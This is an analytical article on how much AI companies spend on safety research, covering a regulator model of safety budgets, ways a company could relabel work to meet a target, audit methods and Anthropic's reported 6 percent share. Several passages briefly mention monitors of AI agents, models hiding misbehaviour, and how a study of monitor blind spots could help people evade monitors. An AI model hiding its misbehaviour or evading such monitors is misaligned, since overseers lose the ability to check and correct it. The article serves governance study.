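If the regulator cared only about preventing catastrophe, it would move far more compute into safety than customers would accept. Gan therefore gives it a service budget, which limits the value of AI services that customers can lose. The budget is a percentage of the value they would have received in the 18 months at full speed. He also forbids delaying any capability by more than 12 months.

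The table shows the effects of different safety budgets if all the extra safety compute comes from customers' share, capability research stays at 50 percent, and the shares never change. Gan reports all the risks except the 46 percent, which follows from his equations.

| Services customers give up | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
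| None | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 23% | 58% |
| 25.5% | 25% | 33% | 46% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 38% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 48% | 31% |

The third row includes both one third of research compute and the AI Futures Project's 25 percent of all compute. In this model, these shares are right if society is willing to give up about a quarter of AI services for 18 months, but too high if it would give up only a tenth. The right safety share therefore depends on a decision about how much to sacrifice, which has to be made outside the model.

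In that row, customers lose 20 of their 45 units of compute, or 44 percent, but only a quarter of the value they get from it. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of compute, so people first give up the uses that matter least to them.

### Why early spending does more

The regulator can lower the risk further at the same cost to customers by spending more of the safety compute early. With the 11.5 percent budget, Gan finds:

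| Rule | Safety share of all compute | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for about a year, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The 14.2 percent follows from how Gan scales his hazards. Early spending taken from customers cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. None of these rules delays any capability.

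Knowledge lasts in this model, so what the company learns in the first month protects it for all 18 months, while what it learns in the last month comes too late for most of the danger. Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers. By month 18 the company has eight times as many chips and a much better model, so moving a percentage point of compute from customers to safety then deprives them of far more services.

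Part of this advantage depends on a debatable assumption. In Gan's baseline, safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so the company learns as much from 5 percent of its chips in the first month as from 5 percent in the last, when it has eight times as many. He shows that if the part of safety learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the company's chips, the effect of compute growth would cancel out. Early knowledge would still protect against more of the danger.

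Better AI could also make later safety research more productive, as OpenAI's Superalignment team expected of its automated researcher. In Gan's model, safety's compute should grow relative to customers' only if the productivity of safety research rises more than about threefold over the period. An automated researcher that worked as OpenAI hoped might well achieve that, but it would have to arrive before the dangerous models do.

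### When capability research should pay

Taking compute from capability research slows progress, so safety knowledge has longer to build up before each dangerous capability arrives. The company also spends longer exposed to hazard at each capability level, but in the baseline this effect is smaller. Moving a unit of compute from capability research to safety removes 25 percent more hazard than moving it from customers.

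Taking the extra safety compute from capability research still hurts customers, because better models reach them later. When development ends, the company no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of that compute, their share rises from 45 percent to 95 percent, and every month of delay postpones the increase. In that case the extra safety compute should come from customers, which removes about a third more hazard for each unit of services lost. If customers can't use any of the freed compute, delay does them little harm, and capability research is the better source by a similar margin. The two sources are equally good if customers' share after development ends is 63.5 percent.

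The best source of safety compute also depends on the size of the safety budget. Each additional unit of compute taken from customers deprives them of more value than the last. Once customers have given up about 30 percent of the value of their services, taking further safety compute from capability research sacrifices less value, even if customers can use all the freed chips later.

A company that already puts most of its compute into capability research should take compute for safety from there first, because losing one unit out of 65 slows that research proportionally less than losing one out of 50. Gan finds that when capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, the compute for safety should come from it regardless of how much customers can use later. He applies this to Anthropic, whose stock-market filing implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first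 half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and safety research, so the share for capability research may be below 64 percent. Gan also argues from the filing that Anthropic already serves less than customers want to buy, so rationing them further would be odd.

Where a small budget comes from hardly matters as long as it is spent early. With a budget of 11.5 percent, letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. With a budget of 69.1 percent, it lowers the risk by 9 to 16 points, depending on what customers can do with the freed compute.

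### Equations and assumptions

Some of these results follow from the form of the equations. Taking safety compute from customers can't delay capability, because the equation for the pace includes the research share but no term for customers. The starting risk doesn't affect where safety compute should come from, because lowering it from 75 to 25 percent, with the effect of safety research held fixed, shrinks every hazard by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the rules unchanged. The case for early spending also holds for a range of numbers, provided that knowledge lasts, learning has the assumed square-root form and safety research doesn't become productive too quickly.

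How far the risk falls depends on the inputs. The 75 percent and 18-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The 50/5/45 split, the value of ε and the returns to safety compute are assumptions. Gan chose the 25 percent case himself as a lower alternative. None of these inputs is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

The effect of safety research is also an assumption. Gan interprets the AI Futures Project's 40 percent risk under good regulation as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and chooses σ to match. He could have read the figure differently, since the project was describing a limit on risk, not a pause. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore depends on the assumption that a year of ordinary safety research greatly reduces the risk.

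The result depends on how far Gan assumes the pause would lower the risk. If the pause would lower it only to 50 percent, the best early-spending rule leaves a risk of 58 percent. If the pause would lower it to 30 percent, the rule leaves 43 percent.

The outcome is much worse if safety research is only a quarter as productive and the dangers stay the same. The risk at full speed is then 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 97 percent. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI beats top human experts, for example because such an AI, if it is still under control, can help align its successors. This is a strong assumption, since AI would be hardest to control at that point. If the danger from such a system continues and only safety knowledge reduces it, the same share leaves a risk of 99 percent.

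The best share varies much less than the risk across Gan's 13 versions of how safety research might work. Gan looks for one constant rule to adopt before knowing which version is true. In the versions without capability spillover, the rule he chooses is always within 0.3 percentage points of the best rule on his list. This is because the limit on customers' losses sets a budget for safety compute, and in these versions the regulator should generally use nearly all of it.

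Spillover is an exception to this pattern. If safety research also advances capability, better models arrive sooner and make up for some of what customers lost. The regulator could then set a larger safety share, as in the toy formula. Not knowing the size of the spillover adds up to 5.9 percentage points of risk at the 11.5 percent budget. By this measure, a regulator would gain more from learning how much safety work speeds up capability research than from learning how productive safety research is.

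### How much more compute safety research could use

Every calculation of a safety share depends on how quickly the benefits of extra safety compute diminish. In Gan's baseline, half of the safety learning at a 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, such as what the company learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 25 percent speeds it up by 62 percent. Doubling the speed takes nine times the original safety compute.

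Gan assumes these returns rather than estimating them, and nobody appears to have published a measurement. If safety research depends mainly on people and time, extra chips do even less. Gan tests a case in which nine tenths of learning needs no dedicated compute. Slowing capability research is then the better option regardless of what customers can use, because it gives all the learning more time, including the part that extra chips wouldn't speed up. A cap on capability research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would suit that case better than a minimum safety share.

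In the model, safety research can also use new compute the day it arrives. Under the two-stage rule, safety compute rises from 5 units to almost 26 at the start. The invented company would not have enough safety researchers to use that much. Even if it keeps safety at a constant 14.8 percent while its compute grows eightfold, safety compute rises from 5 units to about 118 in 18 months.

Suppose instead, for illustration, that the safety teams can usefully triple their compute every six months while the company's total doubles. The safety share then grows by half every six months, from 5 percent to 7.5, 11.3, 16.9 and 25 percent after two years. The period in Gan's model takes 18 months at full speed, so a company that waited for the Automated Coder before starting this growth would finish developing its most dangerous models before safety received a quarter of its compute.

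If that limit is realistic, a company would have to start raising the share well before the Automated Coder for it to be high when early spending does the most good. Automated safety researchers could loosen the limit, but someone would still have to check their work, which may be the part that takes people and time.

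## What counts as safety research and how a share can be checked

In Gan's model, safety compute is a known quantity. At a real company, somebody has to decide which computing jobs count as safety research, and a company that falls short of a target will find it easier to relabel jobs than to change its research.

### Meeting a target on paper

Suppose the invented company must put 20 percent of its research compute into safety, which is 11 of its 55 units. It now uses 5 for safety. It could move 6 more into new safety projects, but it also has easier ways to meet the target.

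An organization could raise its safety share to 20 percent by relabeling 6 units of capability research as safety research, without changing any of the work. For example, it could classify work on a better automatic grader for programming tasks as research on supervising AI.

The company can also raise its reported share by counting less of its compute as research. If it classes its largest training run, which takes 30 units, as product development, its research compute falls to 25 units, and the same 5 units of safety research make up 20 percent of it.

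The company could close most of the gap to the target by counting running costs as safety research. Suppose it uses 3 units to monitor the AI agents that customers run and 4 units for filters that block harmful content, and has so far counted both as part of serving customers. If it relabels them as safety research, it can report 12 units out of 62, or 19 percent.

Or it could take 6 units from capability research and reserve them for a safety team that has no experiments to run on them. That would slow capability research without advancing safety research. Basing the target on compute used rather than reserved would help a little, but a team could still use up its share by rerunning old experiments.

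### Six hard cases

A company can also honestly change its reported share by reclassifying work, because a lot of work makes models both safer and more useful. The table gives invented amounts for six kinds of work at the same company, and the safety share it would report if it reclassified only that kind. The company starts with 5 units of safety research, 3 of which nobody would dispute.

| Work | Units | Where the company counts it now | Safety share of all compute if it reclassifies the work |
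| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training from human feedback | 4 | Capability research | 9% |
| Interpretability | 1 | Safety research | 4% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 1 | Safety research | 4% |
| Monitoring of deployed agents | 3 | Serving customers | 8% |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | Capability research | 7% |
| Content filters | 4 | Serving customers | 9% |

Excluding every doubtful case would put safety research at 3 percent of all compute, and including them all would put it at 18 percent. As a share of research compute, the range would be 5.5 to 29 percent.

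Companies usually use training from human feedback to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and do what people mean. But people also give higher ratings to answers that are correct and well written, so the same training also improves the product. A company could count only the training that uses ratings of harmfulness as safety research. If that were 1 of the 4 units, the safety share would be 6 percent.

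Interpretability research could reveal a hidden goal that a model's answers don't show, or explain why the model fails at a task, and researchers often can't tell beforehand which they will learn. Westover and Sheffield consider it unimportant how a definition classifies work that uses very little compute. That makes sense for a cap on capability research, where counting this company's 1 unit would raise the total from 50 to 51. But the classification matters for a minimum safety share, because the same unit is a fifth of the safety research the company reports.

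Anthropic's safety category includes evaluation, along with alignment and interpretability, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Evaluation includes dangerous-capability tests, which check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. These tests become capability work if the company trains its next model on the tasks it wrote for them. Larsen and Dean put evaluations under internal inference, which is a company's running of models for its own use, and count only the part without significant capability effects as safety. An auditor would therefore need to know what the company did with a test afterwards.

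Monitoring deployed agents prevents harm directly, but running a monitor isn't research. If customers ran twice as many agents, the 3 units of monitoring would become 6, and a company that counted them would report more safety research without doing any. It makes more sense to count the experiments that lead to a better monitor, but not the running of it. The boundary is still blurry, because the AI Futures Project mentions better monitoring as an example of safety research that may need a lot of compute.

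Content filters raise the same problem, and the commercial motive for them is stronger. They reduce misuse, but they also let a company sell a model it might otherwise have to hold back. Developing a filter may take a small fraction of the compute needed to run it on every request, so a company that counted only development would count almost none of the 4 units towards its target.

Cybersecurity covers very different kinds of work. Protecting a model from theft is clearly safety work and needs little compute. Training a model to find software vulnerabilities needs much more, and it also makes the model better at programming. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give such systems as an example of a dual-use capability because they can help both defenders and attackers. Most of the 2 units would probably go to this kind of training, which is the part of cybersecurity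 that looks most like capability research.

### How much safety and capability overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

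Next they ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

"Safetywashing" treats two tests of human preference as alignment benchmarks. On MT-Bench, an AI judge rates a model's answers in 80 conversations. On Chatbot Arena, users choose between answers from two unnamed models. MT-Bench had a 79 percent correlation with capability, measured by a combined score from 12 tests, and Chatbot Arena had a 62 percent correlation. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, though this comparison makes the overlap look slightly too large because the combined score is less noisy than a single test. The correlations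 with training compute alone were nearly the same, at 80 percent for MT-Bench and 62 percent for Chatbot Arena.

A company could therefore train a larger model, see its alignment scores rise and present this as safety progress. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for passing off work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, so researchers' intuitions are a poor guide to what counts as safety research.

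The study covers models from 2024 and earlier. It compares benchmarks, not research projects, so a regulator can't use it to work out how much of a safety project's compute ends up improving capability. The overlap is also incomplete. The paper cites methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general.

Newer evidence suggests that capability can also advance safety, because better models can speed up safety research when progress is easy to score. IFP reports that Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers 5 to 7 days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. This comparison covers only one problem and two people, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

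Chan and colleagues point out that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to know whether safety has improved. For this reason, they say, automation may speed up capability research more than safety research. They recommend that companies compare how much AI helps their safety teams with how much it helps their other teams. A company could start with a staff survey.

### Whether building better models counts

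Some people argue that useful safety research requires companies to build and deploy capable models. This argument has some merit, because some failures appear only in capable systems. For example, researchers could study how hundreds of agents work together on a cyberattack only once models were capable of attempting one. OpenAI's Superalignment plan also depended on building an AI system that could do alignment research. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants to slow capability research, thinks that advancing capabilities when it is safe gives people more time to use capable AI for safety work.

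But the argument shows only that safety researchers need access to capable models. If training those models counted as safety research, the invented company could add its 50 units of capability research to its 5 units of safety research, report a safety share of 100 percent of research compute, and meet any target without changing what it does.

A company could instead count the compute its safety researchers use to run, examine and retrain an existing model, but not the compute used to train it originally. An extra training run would count in full if its only purpose was to study a failure, as with the deliberately misaligned models OpenAI planned to train. Someone who thinks safety depends on better models has a reason to oppose caps on capability research, but can still support a minimum safety share under this rule.

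### Rules for drawing the line

Suppose a team uses 2 units to train a model to explain its reasoning in steps that people can check. This makes the model easier to supervise and its answers more accurate.

| Rule | Does the project count as safety research? |
| --- | --- |
| Main purpose | Yes, if the team started it to improve supervision |
| Ties count as capability | Only if the safety benefit is larger |
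| Any capability effect counts as capability | No |
| Independent classification | The assessor decides, and might count 1 unit |
| Publication | It can, if the company publishes the work |

The main-purpose rule comes closest to how researchers describe their own work. But a team can have several purposes, and a company that needs 2 more units can easily write a project description that names supervision as the main purpose.

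When Anthropic estimated its 6 percent share, it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express's *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. This makes the estimate more conservative, but someone still has to judge whether the work benefits safety more than capability, and nobody has measured either benefit.

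Larsen and Dean avoid the comparison by classing work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability. Westover and Sheffield note that an even simpler rule, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, would meet all their requirements. Experts would agree on how to apply it, and no company could escape it by describing its work differently. Westover and Sheffield add exceptions for narrow safety work, so that companies can use the remaining compute to improve safety, and for narrow product development, so that people outside the companies can use the models. If the exceptions proved too hard to police, they would consider dropping one or both.

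Strict rules like these suit a cap on capability research better than a minimum safety share. Under a minimum, the reasoning project would never count as safety research, however much it helped people supervise the model. A company would have to meet the minimum with work that doesn't improve its products, and some of the most useful safety research might not qualify.

Independent classification would take the decision about what counts as safety research away from the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that one AI classifier could label the jobs that researchers submit to a computing cluster and another the logs of AI agents. If every company used the same classifiers, their figures would be easier to compare, although companies would still differ in how they organise research. A company could still influence the labels, because it writes the code and descriptions being classified. Its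 researchers also know more than an outsider about what a result is worth.

### The publication rule

Under the AI Futures Project's publication rule, auditors would only have to check whether a company had published the work done with its safety allocation, not judge what the work was for. Suppose a new training method costs $100 million in compute to develop and would win the company $150 million of business from rivals that lacked it. If the company has to publish the method, the rivals adopt it too, no customers switch, and the company loses the $100 million it spent. It would do better to develop the method with its capability allocation, where it can keep the result secret. Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company is obviously using safety compute for something else.

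Publication makes the safety allocation less attractive for capability research, but it gives the company little reason to do good safety research. If the method also cuts the company's own running costs by $120 million, the company still gains overall after publishing it. Under a legal minimum, the company must spend the compute on something it will publish anyway, so it compares a capability result with a safety result that costs the same. It may still prefer the capability result if it can use it for a few months before anyone else.

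Requiring the company to publish all its code and outputs could also make its safety research less relevant. The company might keep its production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments to hide them from rivals, and its safety researchers would then study a system unlike the one it sells. The AI Futures Project's exception for code that reveals how models are built would reduce this problem, and researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more in individual cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress was still made public.

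Exceptions will probably be most common for the most useful work, since experiments on a company's latest model reveal the most about that model. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could serve as a guide to building one, and a study of what a monitor misses would help people evade the monitor.

The group considers one alternative competitive with publication. The company could keep its safety research secret. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would adjust the safety minimum based on this estimate.

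The minimums would then depend heavily on the estimate of spillover. Under the group's full minimums and its guess about spillover, the company has the equivalent of 10 units for capability research, 5 of them from spillover. If auditors found that the spillover was worth 10 units, the total would be 15. The government could bring it back to 10 by halving the safety minimum and giving the freed compute to customers, but that would also halve the safety research. Auditors could check a new method by training small models with and without it, though the method may help a large model by a different amount. They would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research again, which the publication rule was meant to avoid.

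### What each check can establish

Compute records can establish how much compute a company used. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, partly because people can measure, report and verify it. Larsen and Dean's database records each research job's owner, chip type, time, GPU-hours, code and datasets. It also links each job to the agent that started it and to any jobs it started. With these records, an auditor could find a large training run that a company had left out of its base.

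The same records can't show whether a job was safety research, and they would miss some compute if a company had a partner do capability research on chips outside the database. Some customers also have agreements that the company won't keep their data, so the records show how much text a model processed for them but not what it was about. A company could hide its own research by running it through such an account.

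Technical methods could make the records harder to falsify. The AI Futures Project mentions secure areas on chips that can confirm which program ran, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim about its computing without revealing the details. A company would probably have to tamper with its hardware to defeat these methods. IFP wants a government and industry consortium to develop such methods and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Even there, an auditor could confirm that a declared program ran but disagree with the company about whether it was safety research.

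Auditors who can read the code and question researchers can better judge a project's purpose. They can't read everything, so Larsen and Dean propose publishing descriptions of a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company classed as something other than capability research. The sample would be weighted towards projects that use more compute. If 5 percent of the compute used by projects in this category went to mislabelled ones, the sample would have about a 79 percent chance of including at least one of them. At 1 percent, the chance would be 26 percent. The method is therefore good at detecting large-scale relabelling, provided readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

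Outside reviewers can also find weaknesses in a company's evidence. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size, wording and level of detail of a survey the report relied on. A safety share based on researchers' descriptions of their own work could have the same problems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. They would have about as much access as the company's internal risk assessment teams and would monitor measurements such as how the company allocates compute.

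Auditors can also check a company's reported share against its staff records. Companies already know how many people work in each team, and Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers spend their time, although staff may object to it. If the invented company reported five times as much safety compute but still had 60 safety researchers, an auditor would have good reason to ask how the extra compute was being used.

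Whistleblowers can report things that no database contains, such as an instruction to relabel projects or managers' repeated refusals of a safety team's requests for chips. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how much compute goes to customers, if penalties for cheating were harsh. IFP also wants Congress to pass whistleblower protections. But an employee has to know about the problem and be willing to risk reporting it, and few employees would know the company's overall safety share.

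Larsen and Dean suggest that executives sign a disclosure every two weeks, at first as part of the safety framework that California law requires and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They expect that liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

Chan and colleagues rate compute data as highly sensitive, partly because it reveals how productive a company's research is. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. An industry total can't show whether a particular company has met its target, so an auditor would need each company's figures.

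Even careful checking leaves some error. Larsen and Dean think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would exceed the 5 units the invented company uses for safety. Auditors could still tell a company that uses 5 units from one that uses 25, but not from one that uses 8.

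Even with better records, people will still disagree about whether training from human feedback is safety research, and about how much an interpretability project helped the next model. A company can make these disagreements matter less by listing the hard cases separately. If the invented company published the amounts in the table of hard cases, one reader could calculate a safety share of 3 percent and another 18 percent, and both would know why their figures differed.

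## Estimates of what is spent on safety now

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier AI company that has published an estimate of its safety share. In September 2026 it said that safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development during one week in July. That is roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of all its compute, depending on how much of the total goes to research and development. Only partial or second-hand figures exist for other companies. Estimates for the wider field mostly count papers or grants, and those counts cannot be converted into a share of company spending.

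### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published the 6 percent alongside a better-known figure, the 26 percent of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". The two figures measure different things. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based the 26 percent on about 15,000 model-development tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, which it grouped into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

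The 26 percent is therefore a share of work, counted in tasks, so a large training run and the repair of a data file could each count as one. The training run might use a million times as much compute as the repair, and the 6 percent is a share of compute. Nobody can work out from the 26 percent how much compute Claude's tasks used.

In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic called its compute figures conservative because it counted ties between safety and capability as capability work.

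How conservative these estimates are depends on how much work advances safety and capability about equally. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research and judges that 6 mainly advance safety, 90 mainly advance capability and 4 advance both equally. Anthropic's rule doesn't count those 4 units as safety, so it gives a safety share of 6 percent. Counting them as safety would give 10 percent, and splitting them evenly would give 8 percent.

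The rule can also make the share larger than a proportional split would. If the 6 units went to projects whose benefits were 60 percent safety and 40 percent capability, the rule would still count all 6. A proportional split would count 3.6 of them and 2 of the 4 tied units, for a total of 5.6. This ignores any safety benefit from the other 90. Although Anthropic's rule leaves out ties, the 6 percent isn't necessarily a lower limit.

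It is also unclear whether the figure includes monitoring. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the compute went toward "safety monitoring". Anthropic does a lot of monitoring of its AI agents. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and one system checked every action before an agent carried it out. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached human reviewers.

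The result could change a great deal depending on whether such monitoring counts as safety research. Suppose agents use 25 of the 100 research units and monitoring them uses another 5. That one-fifth overhead is roughly what OpenAI reported for its own monitoring. If the 6 units included those 5, only 1 would be left for other safety research. If Anthropic counted them elsewhere, adding them would raise the safety share to 11 percent. Ghaffary's wording is probably loose, since Infobae lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of the safety work.

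### What the 12 percent means

Anthropic gave a second compute figure, 12 percent, but news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni describes it as the safety share of compute for research that AI carries out itself. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all the company's AI research compute that went to AI-driven research, in which case it would not measure safety spending.

Soni's version is almost certainly right. Infobae, Business Today and the Israeli newspaper Globes (in *אנתרופיק מציגה*) report the same meaning. Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12 percent went to safety "depending on the type of research being done", which makes sense only if both numbers are shares that went to safety.

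If so, the two figures together limit how much of Anthropic's research compute went to AI-led work. Call that part a, and call the safety share of the remaining research compute r. Then

6% = 12% × a + r × (1 − a)

AI-led work can't have used much more than half of research compute, allowing for rounding, because the safety share of the rest can't be negative. That share was 5.3 percent if AI-led work used a tenth of research compute, 4 percent if it used a quarter, and 2 percent if it used 40 percent.

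The figures don't show why safety's share was higher in AI-led work. Safety researchers may have handed more of their experiments to agents. Or people may still have led the largest training runs, which use a great deal of compute and are almost entirely capability work. In that case, the 12 percent is not evidence that automation favours safety, and the safety share of AI-led compute would fall towards the average for all research once AI led those runs too.

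### From research compute to all compute

Converting the 6 percent into a share of all compute requires knowing how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research, which the company hasn't said. The stock-market filing that Gan uses gives only an upper limit, which is the share of compute spending that didn't go to serving paying customers. That share was 73 percent or more in early 2026, and the filing implies it was at least 62 percent in 2025.

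Gan cites a separate estimate that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that estimate is right and paying customers used the full 38 percent, only 2 percent was left for free users and other internal use. That seems low for a company with a popular free product, so either paying customers used well under 38 percent or the research estimate is a little high.

| Research as a share of all compute | Where the assumption comes from | Anthropic's safety share of all compute |
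| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Estimate for OpenAI in 2025 | 3.0% |
| 60% | Estimate for Anthropic in 2025 | 3.6% |
| 73% | Anthropic in early 2026, if everything outside paying customers were research | 4.4% |
| 75% | Estimate for OpenAI in 2024 | 4.5% |

None of these assumptions fits the sample week exactly, because they are shares of dollars over six months or a year, while the 6 percent is a share of compute over a week. But safety can't have had more than 6 percent of all compute, even if Anthropic had used every chip for research.

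Two other numbers are consistent with this range but don't confirm it, because neither is a measurement. Gan assumed a starting safety share of 5 percent of all compute for his model. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, research without capability effects gets 5.9 percent of research compute, close to Anthropic's 6 percent. But their rule is stricter than Anthropic's and would probably give less than 6 percent if applied to Anthropic's actual records.

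### Changes at Anthropic since July

The July figure is already partly out of date. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), on the Japanese news site マイナビニュース, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in the months before December, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was still moving more than 100 others.

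If about 150 people move in all, the staff share rises by 15 percentage points at a company with 1,000 technical staff, or by 5 points at one with 3,000. But they aren't all going into research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists safety, compliance, monitoring and safeguards among their new areas. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and restricted access to the computing clusters that run its most sensitive models. This work makes it harder to steal a model, but most of it wouldn't count as safety research under the definitions Anthropic seems to use in its compute estimate.

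Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Smaller research projects have continued during the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, although he still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable.

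A delay like this can raise the safety share without any new safety research. In the earlier example, the company has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 for safety. If pretraining would have used 30 units, the delay's effect on the safety share depends on what happens to those 30 units.

| Use of the 30 units | Safety compute | All research compute | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
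| Other capability research | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Serving customers | 6 | 70 | 8.6% |
| 10 to safety research, 20 to customers | 16 | 80 | 20% |

If Anthropic repeated its estimate in December and found 9 percent, readers wouldn't know whether safety research had grown or capability research had shrunk. The company could make this clear, without revealing how many chips it has, by also publishing an index of its safety compute, with July set to 100.

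Soni reports that Anthropic plans to publish its new measures regularly. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing. Regular figures would show trends as long as the company kept the same definitions, even if outsiders disagreed with where it drew the line between safety and capability. There is only one figure so far, so nobody can tell whether the share of Anthropic's compute that goes to safety is rising or falling.

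### Other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the large Chinese developers don't appear to have published a comparable figure for compute or research budgets, or staff counts that separate safety researchers from other employees.

OpenAI comes closest to having a public figure for safety spending, though only through outside reports. Epoch AI's estimates of how much of OpenAI's compute spending goes to research don't separate safety from capability. The reported 1 to 2 percent covers only the Superalignment team, which no longer exists. According to Soni, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six of them. These reports could show whether its safety work is succeeding, but they contain no budget.

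The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index for their practices in areas such as risk assessment and governance. Safety's share of research spending can't be inferred from these grades, because a company could get a good grade by publishing a detailed safety plan while spending little on safety research, or a poor grade while spending a lot.

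Anthropic's 6 percent covers one company for one week, which is not enough to estimate an industry average. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, and a company that expected to look bad would have less reason to publish, which suggests the average is lower. But another company might count monitoring or content filters as safety and report far more than 6 percent.

Anthropic hopes other companies will copy it, and Globes reports that it shared its measurement methods to encourage them. Amodei, its chief executive, calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". He says Anthropic asks the people it hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own strategy, but recent events support his account a little, since OpenAI followed Anthropic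 in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI hasn't followed with a compute figure, which would reveal more to competitors.

The data shouldn't be very hard to collect. Chan and colleagues think companies could track the distribution of compute and the number of researchers relatively easily, and suggest that outside groups could make rough estimates from public sources. Outsiders could probably count researchers using bylines on papers and professional profiles. They would miss people who don't publish, and would have to decide how to classify someone who works on a safety paper and a new model in the same year.

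Comparing the results would take more work. Companies use different mixes of chips, and newer chips do more per hour, so Larsen and Dean would convert everything to a common unit, such as the work of one Nvidia H100 chip. The categories also need to match, and Lifland suggests reporting AI research, safety research and external inference separately.

### Safety's share of published papers

Publication counts cover more of the field, but they don't measure spending. The call in *Science* cited counts in which safety made up 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that safety made up about 2 percent from 2017 to 2022.

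Counts on this scale rely on software to sort papers, and even good software can miscount a small category. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about safety. A program finds 80 percent of those, or 1,600, but also wrongly labels 1 percent of the other 98,000 as safety papers, which adds 980. The count comes to 2,580 papers, or 2.6 percent, and more than a third of them aren't about safety. With the same program, a true share of 1 percent would appear as 1.8 percent. A count of 2 percent is therefore good evidence that safety is a small part of the literature, but not that the share is 2 percent rather than 1 percent.

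The share also depends on which papers count as AI research. Many AI papers apply existing methods to a practical problem, such as finding tumours in scans, and do nothing to make frontier models more capable. If 60,000 of the 100,000 papers were like that, leaving them out would raise the share of 2,000 safety papers from 2 percent to 5 percent.

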